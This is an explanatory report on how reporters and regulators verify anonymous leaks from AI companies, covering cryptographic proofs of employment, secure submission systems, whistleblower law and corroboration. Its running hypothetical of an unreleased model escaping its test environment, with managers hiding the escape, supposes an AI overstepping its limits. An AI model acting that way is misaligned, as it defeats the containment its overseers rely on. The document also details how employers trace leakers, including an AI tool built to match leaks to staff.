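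Google signs the token directly, so this method needs no witness, unlike a web proof. The source also doesn't have to collect colleagues' keys. The website receives less information about the source than a conventional service would. *Nozee*, which describes the tool that inspired StealthNote, contrasts this approach with the workplace app Blind, which requires users to send revealing information such as a work email address.

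However, the source can't choose which group the proof covers. It covers everyone with an address at the domain, so a safety researcher can't use it to show that they belong to the safety team. A ring signature could show this if the team's public keys were available.

### What the employer and Google can see

A zero-knowledge proof hides the source from readers, but it doesn't erase the login records. Google records which account signed in to which app and when. It also lets a company's administrators see which outside apps their staff have used, and block those apps. If a message from "someone at the company" appears and only three employees have ever signed in to StealthNote, the company has three suspects. Using a personal phone at home wouldn't help, because the login is recorded under the work account.

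The nonce can also reveal who the source is. Fischietto's *How It Works* describes a whistleblowing tool that puts a hash of the report in the nonce. Once someone publishes the report, anyone can compute the same hash. If Google had kept the login request, it could match the report to an account. Mixing a secret random value into the hash prevents this. Mempirate describes that precaution in zkLogin, a related system for cryptocurrency payments. A source should check that a whistleblowing tool includes it too.

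Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) worked with Psst, an organisation that supports whistleblowers, to build prototypes of three other ways to verify that a source is an insider. ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* explains that one method checks whether the source is connecting from the company's network, while disguising the source's contact with a verification server. This is fairly weak evidence of employment, because a visitor using the office wifi might pass the same check.

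Another prototype gives the source a unique code, disguised as a grocery list, to email from a work address. The verification server checks the email's DKIM signature and the list. The employer's mail server would keep a copy, but a grocery list is less suspicious than a login to a whistleblowing site. The remaining prototype uses TLSNotary, the web-proof software, to show that the source's LinkedIn account lists a verified work email, without collecting the source's name. This seems the safest of the three for someone who verified the address long ago for ordinary reasons, since producing the proof need not involve the employer's systems.

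Each method has limits, so sources need a choice of several, as ASML's *Selfhood in the Shadows* argues.

### Old tokens, stolen accounts and planted lies

A login token shows that someone could use an account at one moment. The sample token that mempirate prints expires 65 minutes after it was issued. An employee who signed in ten minutes before being dismissed could therefore have an unexpired token for another 55 minutes. The account may stay open longer if the company is slow to close it.

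Someone who kept an expired token could still use Google's signature on it to prove that they once had an account, provided that a copy of Google's old public key survived. That could help a former employee, and ASML designed its email checks to cover former as well as current addresses. But a reader needs to know the token's date to tell former employees from current ones. A zero-knowledge proof can reveal only the month or year, which is safer because a precise time would help the employer search its login records for the source.

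None of these methods can tell an employee from someone who has taken over the employee's account. Maheswaran and colleagues explicitly leave stolen accounts out of Crypto-Book's scope. Hackers tricked John Podesta into revealing a password in 2016, and someone who stole a work login the same way could use it to pose as an employee. An employer has even more power, because its administrators can reset passwords and create accounts. A company that wanted to embarrass a newspaper could set up an account for an imaginary engineer, produce a valid proof and plant a story that it could easily disprove.

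Employees can also lie or be mistaken, and better cryptography would not change that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 false tips come from outsiders and 10 from employees. Every employee can produce a proof of membership, but only 1% of the outsiders can, by stealing an account. About 11 of the 100 false tips would come with a valid proof. If every true tip also came with one, a true tip would be about 9 times as likely as a false tip to have a valid proof. Making accounts impossible to steal would raise that only to 10 times, because the 10 employees with false stories could still prove their membership.

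Many employees also have no access to the facts in question. The signers of the July statement included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer as well as senior scientists. All of them could presumably prove where they worked, but few would have seen an unreleased model's safety test results, so a reporter still has to ask how the source knows.

ASML and Psst also want to keep reports encrypted until several people have reported the same kind of problem at the same company, which would spare the first person from coming forward alone. This would work only if the system could tell three employees from one employee who sent three reports, which is another use for linkable signatures.

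### How 3,000 possible sources become four

A source's anonymity set is the group of people who, as far as an observer can tell, could be the source. Sources at large AI companies start with large sets. Thezvi quotes LinkedIn figures from July 2026 of 5,567 employees for Anthropic and 10,473 for OpenAI. But details that show how a source knows something also shrink the set.

At an imaginary company with 3,000 employees, a source posts a StealthNote message saying that managers ignored a failed safety test. When asked for more, the source says they belong to the team of 12 that ran the test, then repeats a manager's remark from a meeting that only four members of the team attended.

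| What the company knows about the source | Possible sources | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Works at the company | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| Belongs to the team that ran the test | 12 | 8% |
| Attended the meeting | 4 | 25% |

The zero-knowledge proof stays secure throughout. Rivest and colleagues wrote that a ring signature would give the whistleblower "perfect protection" even if a judge forced the journalist to hand over the signed document. The signature does provide that protection, but the message itself can still reveal who the source is.

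The risk may be higher than 25%, because the company can use what it knows about each person. If one of the four had objected to the model's release in writing, managers might think that person seven times as likely to be the source as each of the others, which would put the chance at 70%.

A second message can put the source at greater risk. Suppose it describes another meeting, and only one person attended both meetings. If the company knows that the same source wrote both messages, it can identify the source. A linkable signature could reveal that the messages came from the same person. Maheswaran and colleagues recognise a similar risk when someone signs in to different websites as a member of different groups.

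A small set is also dangerous for people who leaked nothing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 deny being the source of a press leak. Such a denial is very hard to prove. Rivest and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which the signer generates the other members' random inputs from secret seeds. Ana could then prove that Chloe had not signed by publishing the seed for Chloe's input. But in a ring of four, clearing one colleague leaves only three possible sources, and a source could be forced to identify themselves by revealing the seeds.

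A source can limit the damage by telling the reporter more than they tell the public. The reporter might hear about the meeting and question the source closely, then publish only the proof that the source works at the company. Readers could check that the message came from someone with a company account, but they would have to take the reporter's word that this person was in a position to know.

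## How can evidence reach outsiders without exposing its source?

In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), printed a classified report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. The Intercept sent the NSA a copy to check whether it was authentic. The NSA noticed that the pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. Its records showed that six people had printed it, and one of them, Winner, had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. The FBI arrested Winner two days before the story appeared, and a judge sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

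The Intercept also published a scan of the report. Robert Graham, the security expert who later verified the Hunter Biden email, found on it a pattern of tiny yellow dots, which many colour printers add to every page. The dots encoded the printer's serial number and the time of printing, 6:20 on 9 May. This is useful evidence of authenticity, since an outsider would be unlikely to know the serial number of an NSA printer, but it would also have led the NSA to the printer. The FBI's affidavit does not mention the dots, and investigators had little need of them because they had a list of only six names.

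In many leaks, a reporter most wants to check the exact wording, the hidden details in a file and the untouched original, but an employer can use all of them to find the source.

### How an employer traces a leak

A raw email with a valid DKIM signature usually names the account that received it, and blanking out the name breaks the signature. A document's metadata may include the name of the person who saved it. Deleting the metadata changes the file's hash, so the public copy no longer matches any timestamp the source obtained for the original.

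An employer can also mark the text itself. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences, in a different pattern for each person. Twelve gaps between sentences allow 4,096 patterns (2¹²), enough for every employee of a fairly large company. Retyping the email removes the extra spaces, but not a mark based on word choice.

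In February 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had automated part of its search for leakers. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of case summaries, OpenAI's security staff built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. Staff gave it news articles, which it compared with the internal material to work out who had access to the leaked information. The story relies on one anonymous source, and it is unclear whether the tool ever identified anyone.

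An ordinary search finds a leaked sentence only if the reporter quotes it almost word for word. A language model can presumably match a paraphrase too, so rewording a document protects its source less than it used to. But access to a document is weak evidence that someone leaked it. If the match is a message in a Slack channel that 400 people could read, the company has 400 suspects and needs further evidence, such as a record of who copied the message.

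A reporter can reduce the risk by checking the original in private and publishing only the facts it supports. When asking the company for comment, the reporter can usually send a list of those facts instead of the document. This might not have protected Winner, because the NSA would still have had its printing records. But if the NSA hadn't seen the creases, it would also have had to consider everyone who had read the report on a screen.

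In August 2025 Reuters described a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. According to AIWI, the source was an anonymous Meta employee. Meta confirmed that the document was real. A company has little reason to confirm a damaging forgery, so readers had good evidence that the document was genuine without examining it themselves.

### What SecureDrop and CoverDrop hide

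Contacting a newsroom can also expose a source, because phone companies, email providers and employers keep records of who contacted whom. Dozens of newsrooms use SecureDrop, the submission system that Crypto-Book builds on, to avoid creating such records.

The source opens the newsroom's SecureDrop page in Tor, a browser that passes each connection through several volunteers' computers so that no single volunteer can see both who the source is and which site they are visiting. SecureDrop gives the source a codename made of random words and encrypts any files they upload. A journalist opens the files on a computer that never connects to the internet. The source can later use the codename to read the journalist's reply. The newsroom owns the server, so a court could not order an outside company to hand over the messages.

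SecureDrop does not hide that someone is using Tor. In 2013 a Harvard student sent the university hoax bomb threats through Tor, and investigators found him by checking who had used Tor on the campus network shortly beforehand. An insider who opened SecureDrop at work could stand out in the same way. The system also can't protect a source whose work laptop records every file they copy, and it doesn't remove details in a document that could identify them. The server handles each new file before encrypting it, so a hacker who controlled the server could read files as they arrived.

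CoverDrop, a design by researchers at the University of Cambridge, tries to keep people who contact journalists from standing out. The Guardian added a messaging service based on it to its phone app in June 2025. Every copy of the app regularly sends the Guardian a small encrypted message, which is almost always meaningless. When a source writes to a journalist, the real message replaces a meaningless one, so someone watching the network sees the same traffic from the source as from any other reader. The app also keeps an encrypted file of the same size on every reader's phone, so finding the file doesn't show that the phone's owner has contacted anyone.

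CoverDrop carries short text messages, so it is better for making first contact than for sending a long report. The source will probably have to send any documents another way, perhaps through SecureDrop. Spyware on the phone, or an employer's monitoring software, could still read the messages as the source types them. Neither system checks whether the source is an insider, so a hoaxer gets the same protection.

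### Asking an anonymous source questions

Both systems let a journalist reply without learning who the source is. The journalist can then ask how many trials a test had, or which version of the model the team used, whereas an anonymous letter contains only what the source thought to include. Newton exposed the food-delivery hoax largely by continuing to ask for things the hoaxer couldn't supply.

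Suppose, for illustration, that an employee would correctly answer a question about the company's internal software 90% of the time and an outsider would guess correctly 30% of the time. One correct answer is 3 times as likely from an employee as from an outsider. If the questions are independent, five correct answers are 243 times as likely (3 to the 5th power). The ratio would be much smaller for an outsider who had stolen internal files. The journalist also needs a way to check the answers, such as a former employee willing to help.

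A source's answers can narrow down who they might be, but some questions are safer than others. Most employees could describe the page for booking a meeting room, so a correct description supports the source's claim to work there without singling anyone out. To find out whether the source saw a safety test, the journalist still has to ask riskier questions.

### The EU's reporting tool

Regulators can offer the same kind of inbox. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, runs a reporting tool. People can use it if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models or of other AI systems the office oversees. They can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. Officials can then ask questions through the tool's inbox, and the insider can answer without giving a name.

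*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who can use the tool. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell the insider within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It should report its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

Only three EU AI Office staff members receive reports from its whistleblowing channel, and they need the insider's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). These promises look good as written, but AIWI could not verify that the office keeps them. AIWI also advised on the drafting of the channel's policies, so its assessment is not wholly independent.

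People outside the EU can also use the tool. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a test report that no American regulator has asked for, but EU law would not protect that engineer from dismissal. AIWI says the protection applies to people whose contracts come under EU law, so confidentiality is the main safeguard for most staff at American AI companies.

An insider doesn't need proof to submit a report. AIWI explains that EU protection requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true at the time. This standard is sensible because officials can look for further evidence themselves, and an insider who tries to collect a complete file leaves more traces.

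### Reporting under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, permits and protects internal reports to people with the authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on any investigation. Companies must post notices of employees' rights. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) considers this notice requirement one of the law's strengths.

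An internal report can be useful evidence later, even if managers ignore it. If an employee warns of a danger in March and the company claims in June that nobody knew, the report shows otherwise. But an employee who relies on the company's copy must trust the company to keep it. An anonymous report is riskier still, since a manager who recognises the problem may know who has been complaining about it.

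Insiders can report catastrophic risks to California's attorney general or to a federal authority. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what happens next, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Companies' own reports go to a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services. According to CalMatters (2025), companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or injury. If the two agencies shared the reports they receive, they could more easily check an insider's account of an incident against the company's.

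California's *SB 53* exempts insiders' reports from the state's public records law. Without that exemption, a company could request a report and examine it for clues about who wrote it.

It is not yet clear how many people have used either the European or the Californian channel. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymous totals every year from January 2027. In AIWI's collection of anonymous cases, most insiders went to the press. That may partly reflect how AIWI found the cases, since a report that stays with a regulator seldom becomes public.

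### Does the law protect copying documents or going public?

A source may have to copy a document before giving it to a regulator or a reporter, and an employer can punish the copying even if it can't punish the report. European law addresses this most clearly. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. Under the directive, people are not liable for obtaining the information they report unless the way they obtained it was itself a crime. According to its preamble, this protection covers copying documents they could lawfully see, or removing them from the building, even if their contract forbids it.

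The directive also protects some people who go to the press. They generally have to report to the authorities first and wait for the deadline to pass without suitable action. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authorities would fail to act or would expose them to retaliation. An engineer with a European contract who copied a test report, sent it to the AI Office and heard nothing for six months would therefore have a good case for taking it to a newspaper.

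American protection is narrower. SB 53 covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would probably not help a recruiter who saw a worrying memo. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) adds that the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 separately protects reports that a company has broken the law's own rules. A company that retaliates risks a penalty of $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

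The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover more people and more dangers. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Two senators offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and it was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it that August.

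The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect only a "lawful act" of giving information to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or certain people within the company. It doesn't mention copying documents, and an employer could argue that an employee who copied files in breach of a contract had not acted lawfully. An existing federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But it doesn't excuse breaking into files or cover reports of dangers that are legal.

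| | EU Whistleblower Directive | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Still a bill in August 2026 |
| Who it covers | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a work connection | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors |
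| Telling the press | Sometimes protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Copying documents | Usually protected, unless obtaining them was a crime | No specific rule | No specific rule; only "lawful" acts count |

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill of that name but want it to protect people who go public when reporting has failed or the danger is imminent. They also object to its defining a violation as a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, arguing that the insider might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. That could make it harder for sources to stay hidden. One test report may be enough to show a danger, but showing a poor response could take meeting notes and managers' emails, which fewer people can see. The bill partly addresses this by protecting people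 who reasonably believe there is a violation, even if they are wrong.

Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove. To win a case, an employee generally has to show that they made a report and that it contributed to their dismissal, so someone who reported anonymously has to give up their anonymity and prove that the report was theirs. Evidence such as the EU tool's confirmation of receipt could help them prove this, but keeping it is risky if the employer can search their devices.

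### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Evidence can also leave a company through an outside evaluator it has invited in. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that even this route can be risky, although it should be one of the safest because nobody has to hide. The two sides disagree about what happened.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and the programme manager Jasmine Wang. It said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* that an unnamed person told Bloomberg the three had allegedly given company details to an outside testing group, including some about how OpenAI builds its systems.

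Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while it investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's request. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's account that OpenAI told him aloud, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said. Balesni says OpenAI complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations. In a joint letter, the three say that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

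Wang's case is different because she says the reason OpenAI gave was that she had opened the executive's email. According to Wang, the company had given her access to the account for recruiting, and the IT department did not remove that access when she asked.

OpenAI disputes their account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. But it has not said publicly what the violations were.

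Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have shared something the company's procedures didn't allow. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not discussing former employees in detail, but its general statement is still weak evidence. The employees also have an interest in the outcome, but their accounts are more specific, so records such as Wang's request to the IT department could confirm or contradict them.

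Koch and the other whistleblower advocates find the timing of the dismissals hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promises. They say the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent evaluator. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, OpenAI also dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak in April 2024, and Aschenbrenner later said the reason was a safety document shared with outside researchers. Employees may reasonably conclude that sharing documents with outside researchers is dangerous, though one similar case doesn't show that the 2026 dismissals were unfair.

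The three also write in their letter that they fear OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving METR and other auditors less access. If so, outsiders would lose a source of evidence that doesn't depend on anonymous leaks. Whistleblower law would help little, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists a private evaluator among the people an employee may safely tell. Gitau and colleagues also warn that the bill would not protect a researcher at an outside testing organisation who discovered that an AI company had reported its results selectively, because the researcher doesn't work for the company.

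## How can a leak be corroborated without trusting the file?

Sources who want to stay hidden often remove information that a signature check would need, for example by retyping a memo, deleting its metadata or reading a few lines aloud. A reporter can still look for corroboration, which is evidence for the claim that does not depend on the original source.

Corroboration matters because many AI leaks are anonymous. By early 2026, AIWI had published 16 anonymous cases, which were the ones about AI safety from a set of 30 covering March 2025 to February 2026. Some relied on a single insider and others on more than 30 people. Because AIWI chose the cases and nearly all had already appeared in the press, the count doesn't show how many leaks reporters received and failed to confirm.

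### Six checks, with the company last

Take the invented incident report from earlier, which describes an unreleased model escaping its test environment and managers hiding the escape. A reporter could test it in this order:

1. **Establish the source's access.** The reporter asks how the source came to see the report and whether other people in the same job could see it. Proof of employment is only a start, because most employees would never have opened the file.
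2. **Obtain the original.** An exported file or raw message is better than a screenshot. If handing it over is too dangerous, the source can open it on their own screen while the reporter watches, and the reporter can ask to see the files next to it.
3. **Test details that were not public.** The reporter lists names, dates and procedures in the report that an outsider could not have looked up when the report was supposedly written, then finds ways to check them.
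4. **Find people who do not depend on the source.** The best are people who saw the event, or its effects, for themselves.
5. **Show the material to a specialist.** Someone who has run similar tests can look for mistakes that the reporter would miss.
6. **Put specific claims to the company.** The company should have a fair chance to confirm, correct or explain each one.

How strongly a private detail supports a leaked file depends on whether the reporter got the file before the detail became public. Suppose an incident report dated March correctly gives the name of a model that the company announced in June. If the reporter first saw the file in July, the name is almost no evidence that the report is real, since a forger could have read the announcement. If the reporter already had the file in May, the name is good evidence. It therefore helps to timestamp a leaked file on arrival and list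 the details that are still secret, because later announcements may confirm them. A detail too new for the file's date suggests forgery, as the whitening agent in the paper of the Hitler Diaries did.

The reporter can send a specialist an exact, retyped copy of the technical pages instead of the whole file. In the food-delivery hoax, an engineer found errors that the reporter could not have seen. An AI evaluator might notice that a table gives a success rate of exactly 40% from 12 trials, which is impossible because 40% of 12 is 4.8. But if the specialist finds no mistakes, that shows only that the report is plausible.

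A reporter contacts the company last because a question alerts it. After Reuters asked Meta about its chatbot rules in August 2025, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt with children. In March 2026, Anthropic closed public access to a store of draft blog posts after Fortune told it about them. Both responses were reasonable, but a reporter who had asked before saving a copy could have lost the evidence.

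Specific questions also get more useful answers than general ones, which invite a blanket denial. If the reporter asks whether a named model left its test environment on 14 May and who decided not to report it, the company may confirm part of the story or correct a detail. It may also issue a specific denial, which somebody with access to the records could later contradict.

### Micah Lee's two dataset checks

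In an excerpt published by The Intercept from the book *Hacks, Leaks, and Revelations*, the journalist and programmer Micah Lee describes two cases in which Lee found another way to establish the facts in a leak.

America's Frontline Doctors, an anti-vaccine group, worked with companies that offered medical consultations at a distance. In late 2021 an anonymous hacker sent Lee a huge set of these companies' records on patients and their prescriptions. The hacker claimed to have collected them by sending thousands of requests to one company's website. Lee opened an account there and found that the site asked for exactly the information in the records, and that category names and ID numbers also matched. This supported the hacker's claim about where the data came from, but anyone could have opened an account, copied the format and invented the patients.

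Lee therefore needed evidence about the patients themselves. A different hacker had earlier taken data, including about 38,000 users' email addresses, from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Lee wrote a short program to compare these with the addresses of the 72,000 patients who had paid, and found several people in both sets. Some had posted publicly on Gab about their treatment. According to the leaked records, one patient had a consultation four days after opening an account. About a month later, that person posted on Gab that the drugs had arrived.

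This is good evidence because the two datasets came from different hackers and different companies. It isn't conclusive, since a forger with a copy of the Gab data could have invented medical records to fit people's posts. That would have been fairly easy for a few patients, though the forger would have had to expect someone to make this comparison. The matches are also little evidence that any other particular record is genuine, so they would not have ruled out a few forged entries in a mostly genuine set.

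The second example was a private Twitter group run by supporters of WikiLeaks. In early 2018 a member known as Hazelpress sent Lee a saved web page with about 11,000 messages covering two and a half years. Anyone can edit a saved web page. Hazelpress then gave Lee the username and password for the account. Lee logged in and found the same conversation on Twitter, with frequent posts from WikiLeaks' verified account. Lee also used a program to download a separate copy to compare with the one Hazelpress had sent.

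Lee reasoned that only someone inside Twitter could have made false messages appear there, and that even an insider would have found it very hard. Lee could therefore rely on the messages without knowing who Hazelpress was. Hazelpress later came forward as Mary-Emma Holly, a former WikiLeaks volunteer. The check was less able to show whether any messages were missing. If a member can delete messages from their own view of a conversation, the deleted messages will be missing from both copies, because both came through the same account. A copy from another member's account would help to reveal such gaps.

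The same method is harder to use inside an AI company. A reporter who logged in to the company's chat system with an employee's password might break the law, and the login would probably leave a record pointing to the employee. A safer approach would be to ask another employee who already has access to the conversation what it contains. That person could confirm the important messages from memory, or look at them again if that would not seem unusual.

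### When two sources count as one

In the earlier example, the easily forged incident report left the reporter with odds of 2 to 9 that managers had hidden an escape, a probability of about 18%. An engineer then tells the reporter that they saw it happen. If this account has a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds become 20 to 9, or about 69%.

A second engineer then gives a similar account. How far it should move the reporter depends on where the second engineer got the information:

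| How the second engineer knows | Likelihood ratio of the second account | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw separate evidence and never discussed it with the first engineer | 10 | 200 to 9 | 96% |
| Saw some evidence but also talked it over with the first engineer | 2 | 40 to 9 | 82% |
| Only heard about it from the first engineer | 1 | 20 to 9 | 69% |

Someone who is only repeating a colleague's story would repeat it whether or not it was true, so the second account adds nothing. The ratio for the second account should be how much more likely that account is if the story is true than if it is false, given that the first engineer has already told it. Likewise, if the first engineer also supplied the incident report, a liar could have produced both, so a ratio of 10 for the engineer's account is probably too high.

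Reporters can test whether accounts are independent by asking each person how, when, and from whom they found out. If two engineers give the same wrong date for the escape, one has probably copied the other, or both have read the same inaccurate message. Accounts with small differences that fit the speakers' jobs are more reassuring than accounts that match word for word.

This is why the number of sources in a news story can be misleading. AIWI lists a September 2025 story in which more than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for child sexual abuse material. These workers reviewed conversations with the company's chatbot, so many of them had presumably seen different requests. If thirty people had instead attended the same meeting, their accounts would be good evidence of what a manager said there, but the only evidence for the events the manager described would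 be the manager's word.

### Sealed reports that open when they match

Several employees may know about a problem while each waits for someone else to report it first. An allegation escrow addresses this by keeping reports sealed until enough of them match. The Harvard lab and whistleblower organisation that built the disguised grocery list want to offer technology workers something similar.

Rajan, Qin and colleagues published one such protocol in *Callisto* (2018). They designed it for victims of sexual misconduct who would come forward if they knew that someone else had accused the same person. With small invented numbers, and an incident in place of an accused person, it would work like this:

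1. Ana enters an agreed label for the incident. A server helps Ana's computer turn the label into two secret numbers, 3 and 20, without learning the label. Anyone else who enters the same label gets the same two numbers.
2. The numbers describe a straight line that starts at a height of 20 and rises by 3 with each step. The starting height, 20, is the key that unlocks the reports.
3. Each employee has a different position along the line. Ana, at position 2, deposits the height there, which is 26, along with a sealed report.
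4. Ben later enters the same label. At position 5 the height is 35, so Ben deposits that.
5. The system now has two points. The line rises by 9 over three steps, so it rises by 3 per step and must have started at 20. A legal counsellor can now open both reports and contact Ana and Ben.

Ana's point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line with any starting height could pass through it. A second report from Ana produces the same point, so one person with one account can't create a match.

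The main weakness is false matches. One person with two accounts could file both reports. Someone working for the company could also guess the label and file a fake report to open a genuine one. In Callisto's design, only the counsellor sees the opened reports, which limits what the person who filed the fake would learn, but the counsellor could still mistake the fake for corroboration.

Matches can also happen by accident. Callisto identifies an accused person by something fairly unique, such as the address of a social media profile, but an incident at an AI company has no obvious equivalent. If employees of one company file 60 sealed reports and choose from 10 broad categories, such as "failed safety test", each category will contain about six reports and almost all will open, even if they describe different problems. With 1,000 narrow labels, about two of the 1,770 possible pairs of reports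 would still match by chance if people chose labels at random. But narrow labels can prevent genuine matches. If Ana calls the incident a "sandbox escape" and Ben calls it "unauthorised network access", neither report will open.

Even a genuine match doesn't prove that the two accounts are independent, because Ana and Ben may have read the same rumour. But the escrow preserves what each wrote before hearing from the other, which helps the counsellor judge how much they really know.

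### Documents the companies confirmed

Reuters had an unusually strong document for its story about Meta's chatbot rules. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' reprint of the story, gives the document's title as "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document set out what staff and contractors should accept when training Meta's chatbots. In one example, it allowed a chatbot to call a shirtless eight-year-old "a masterpiece".

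Meta confirmed that the document was authentic but disputed what it meant. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", but admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. According to the document, legal, policy and engineering staff, including Meta's chief ethicist, had approved the rules. This detail would still need support from meeting records or the people named.

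Outsiders also can't tell from the rules how often the chatbots followed them. The Wall Street Journal had separately reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. This evidence is useful because it came from the chatbots' behaviour, not the leaked rules. Meta declined to release the revised document, so outsiders could not check the new wording.

Fortune didn't need an insider for its March 2026 story about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), the company had accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them, including a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. A researcher at a security company and another at the University of Cambridge found the material separately, and Fortune asked the Cambridge researcher to assess it.

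Finding the files on a store that Anthropic used was much better evidence than receiving copies from a stranger, because Fortune and both researchers could all see the same source without trusting each other's copies. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model and blamed "human error" for the exposure. It described the files as early drafts, which fits the blog post's apparent use of two names, Mythos and Capybara, for the same model.

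Anthropic also repeated in public that the model was a "step change" in performance. But the draft went further, calling it "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Fortune had good evidence that Anthropic had written this sentence, but no evidence from outside the company that it was true. A company has reasons to exaggerate in a product announcement, even about the product's dangers.

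### Accounts from people without a leaked document

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had to safety-test its newest models from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the story, attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

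OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published soon afterward, reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent 15 days assessing the new models. That is longer than "days" may suggest but far shorter than six months. The figure is strong evidence for METR's part of the testing, because OpenAI had little reason to understate the time it allowed, but it doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had.

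The same document partly supports another complaint in the Financial Times story. A former employee had criticised the testing of "checkpoints", earlier versions of a model still in development. METR did use earlier checkpoints in its assessment. However, OpenAI says it also gave outside assessors the final candidates for release, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI considers checkpoints nearly identical to the finished models. An outsider would need test results from both versions to settle that disagreement.

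The shorter tests also don't prove that OpenAI missed something dangerous. The company said automation had made testing more efficient, which could explain some of the difference. But AIWI's summary includes a tester's warning that people did not find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities until two months into testing. Comparing what each round of tests covered would be more informative than comparing the number of days.

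Reuters relied on a similar kind of evidence in November 2026, when five people described years of warnings about security at OpenAI. According to AsiaOne's reprint, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), staff had told executives and the board that outsiders could obtain the company's technical secrets fairly easily. Their main example was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read about projects unrelated to their own work.

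OpenAI did not deny having a shared repository. It replied that much of its most sensitive work was in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared one did not hold all its code or its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Both descriptions could be accurate. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources both said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

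Some support came from outside this group. In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. A charge doesn't prove the allegation, but if it is true, an employee could easily find some sensitive information. That information concerned travel plans, so it doesn't show whether model secrets were as easy to find.

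The New York Times viewed the emails in which two employees warned about poor monitoring during tests. Those emails make it more plausible that OpenAI's managers put speed ahead of security warnings, but they don't confirm the complaints about the code repository, which concern a different problem.

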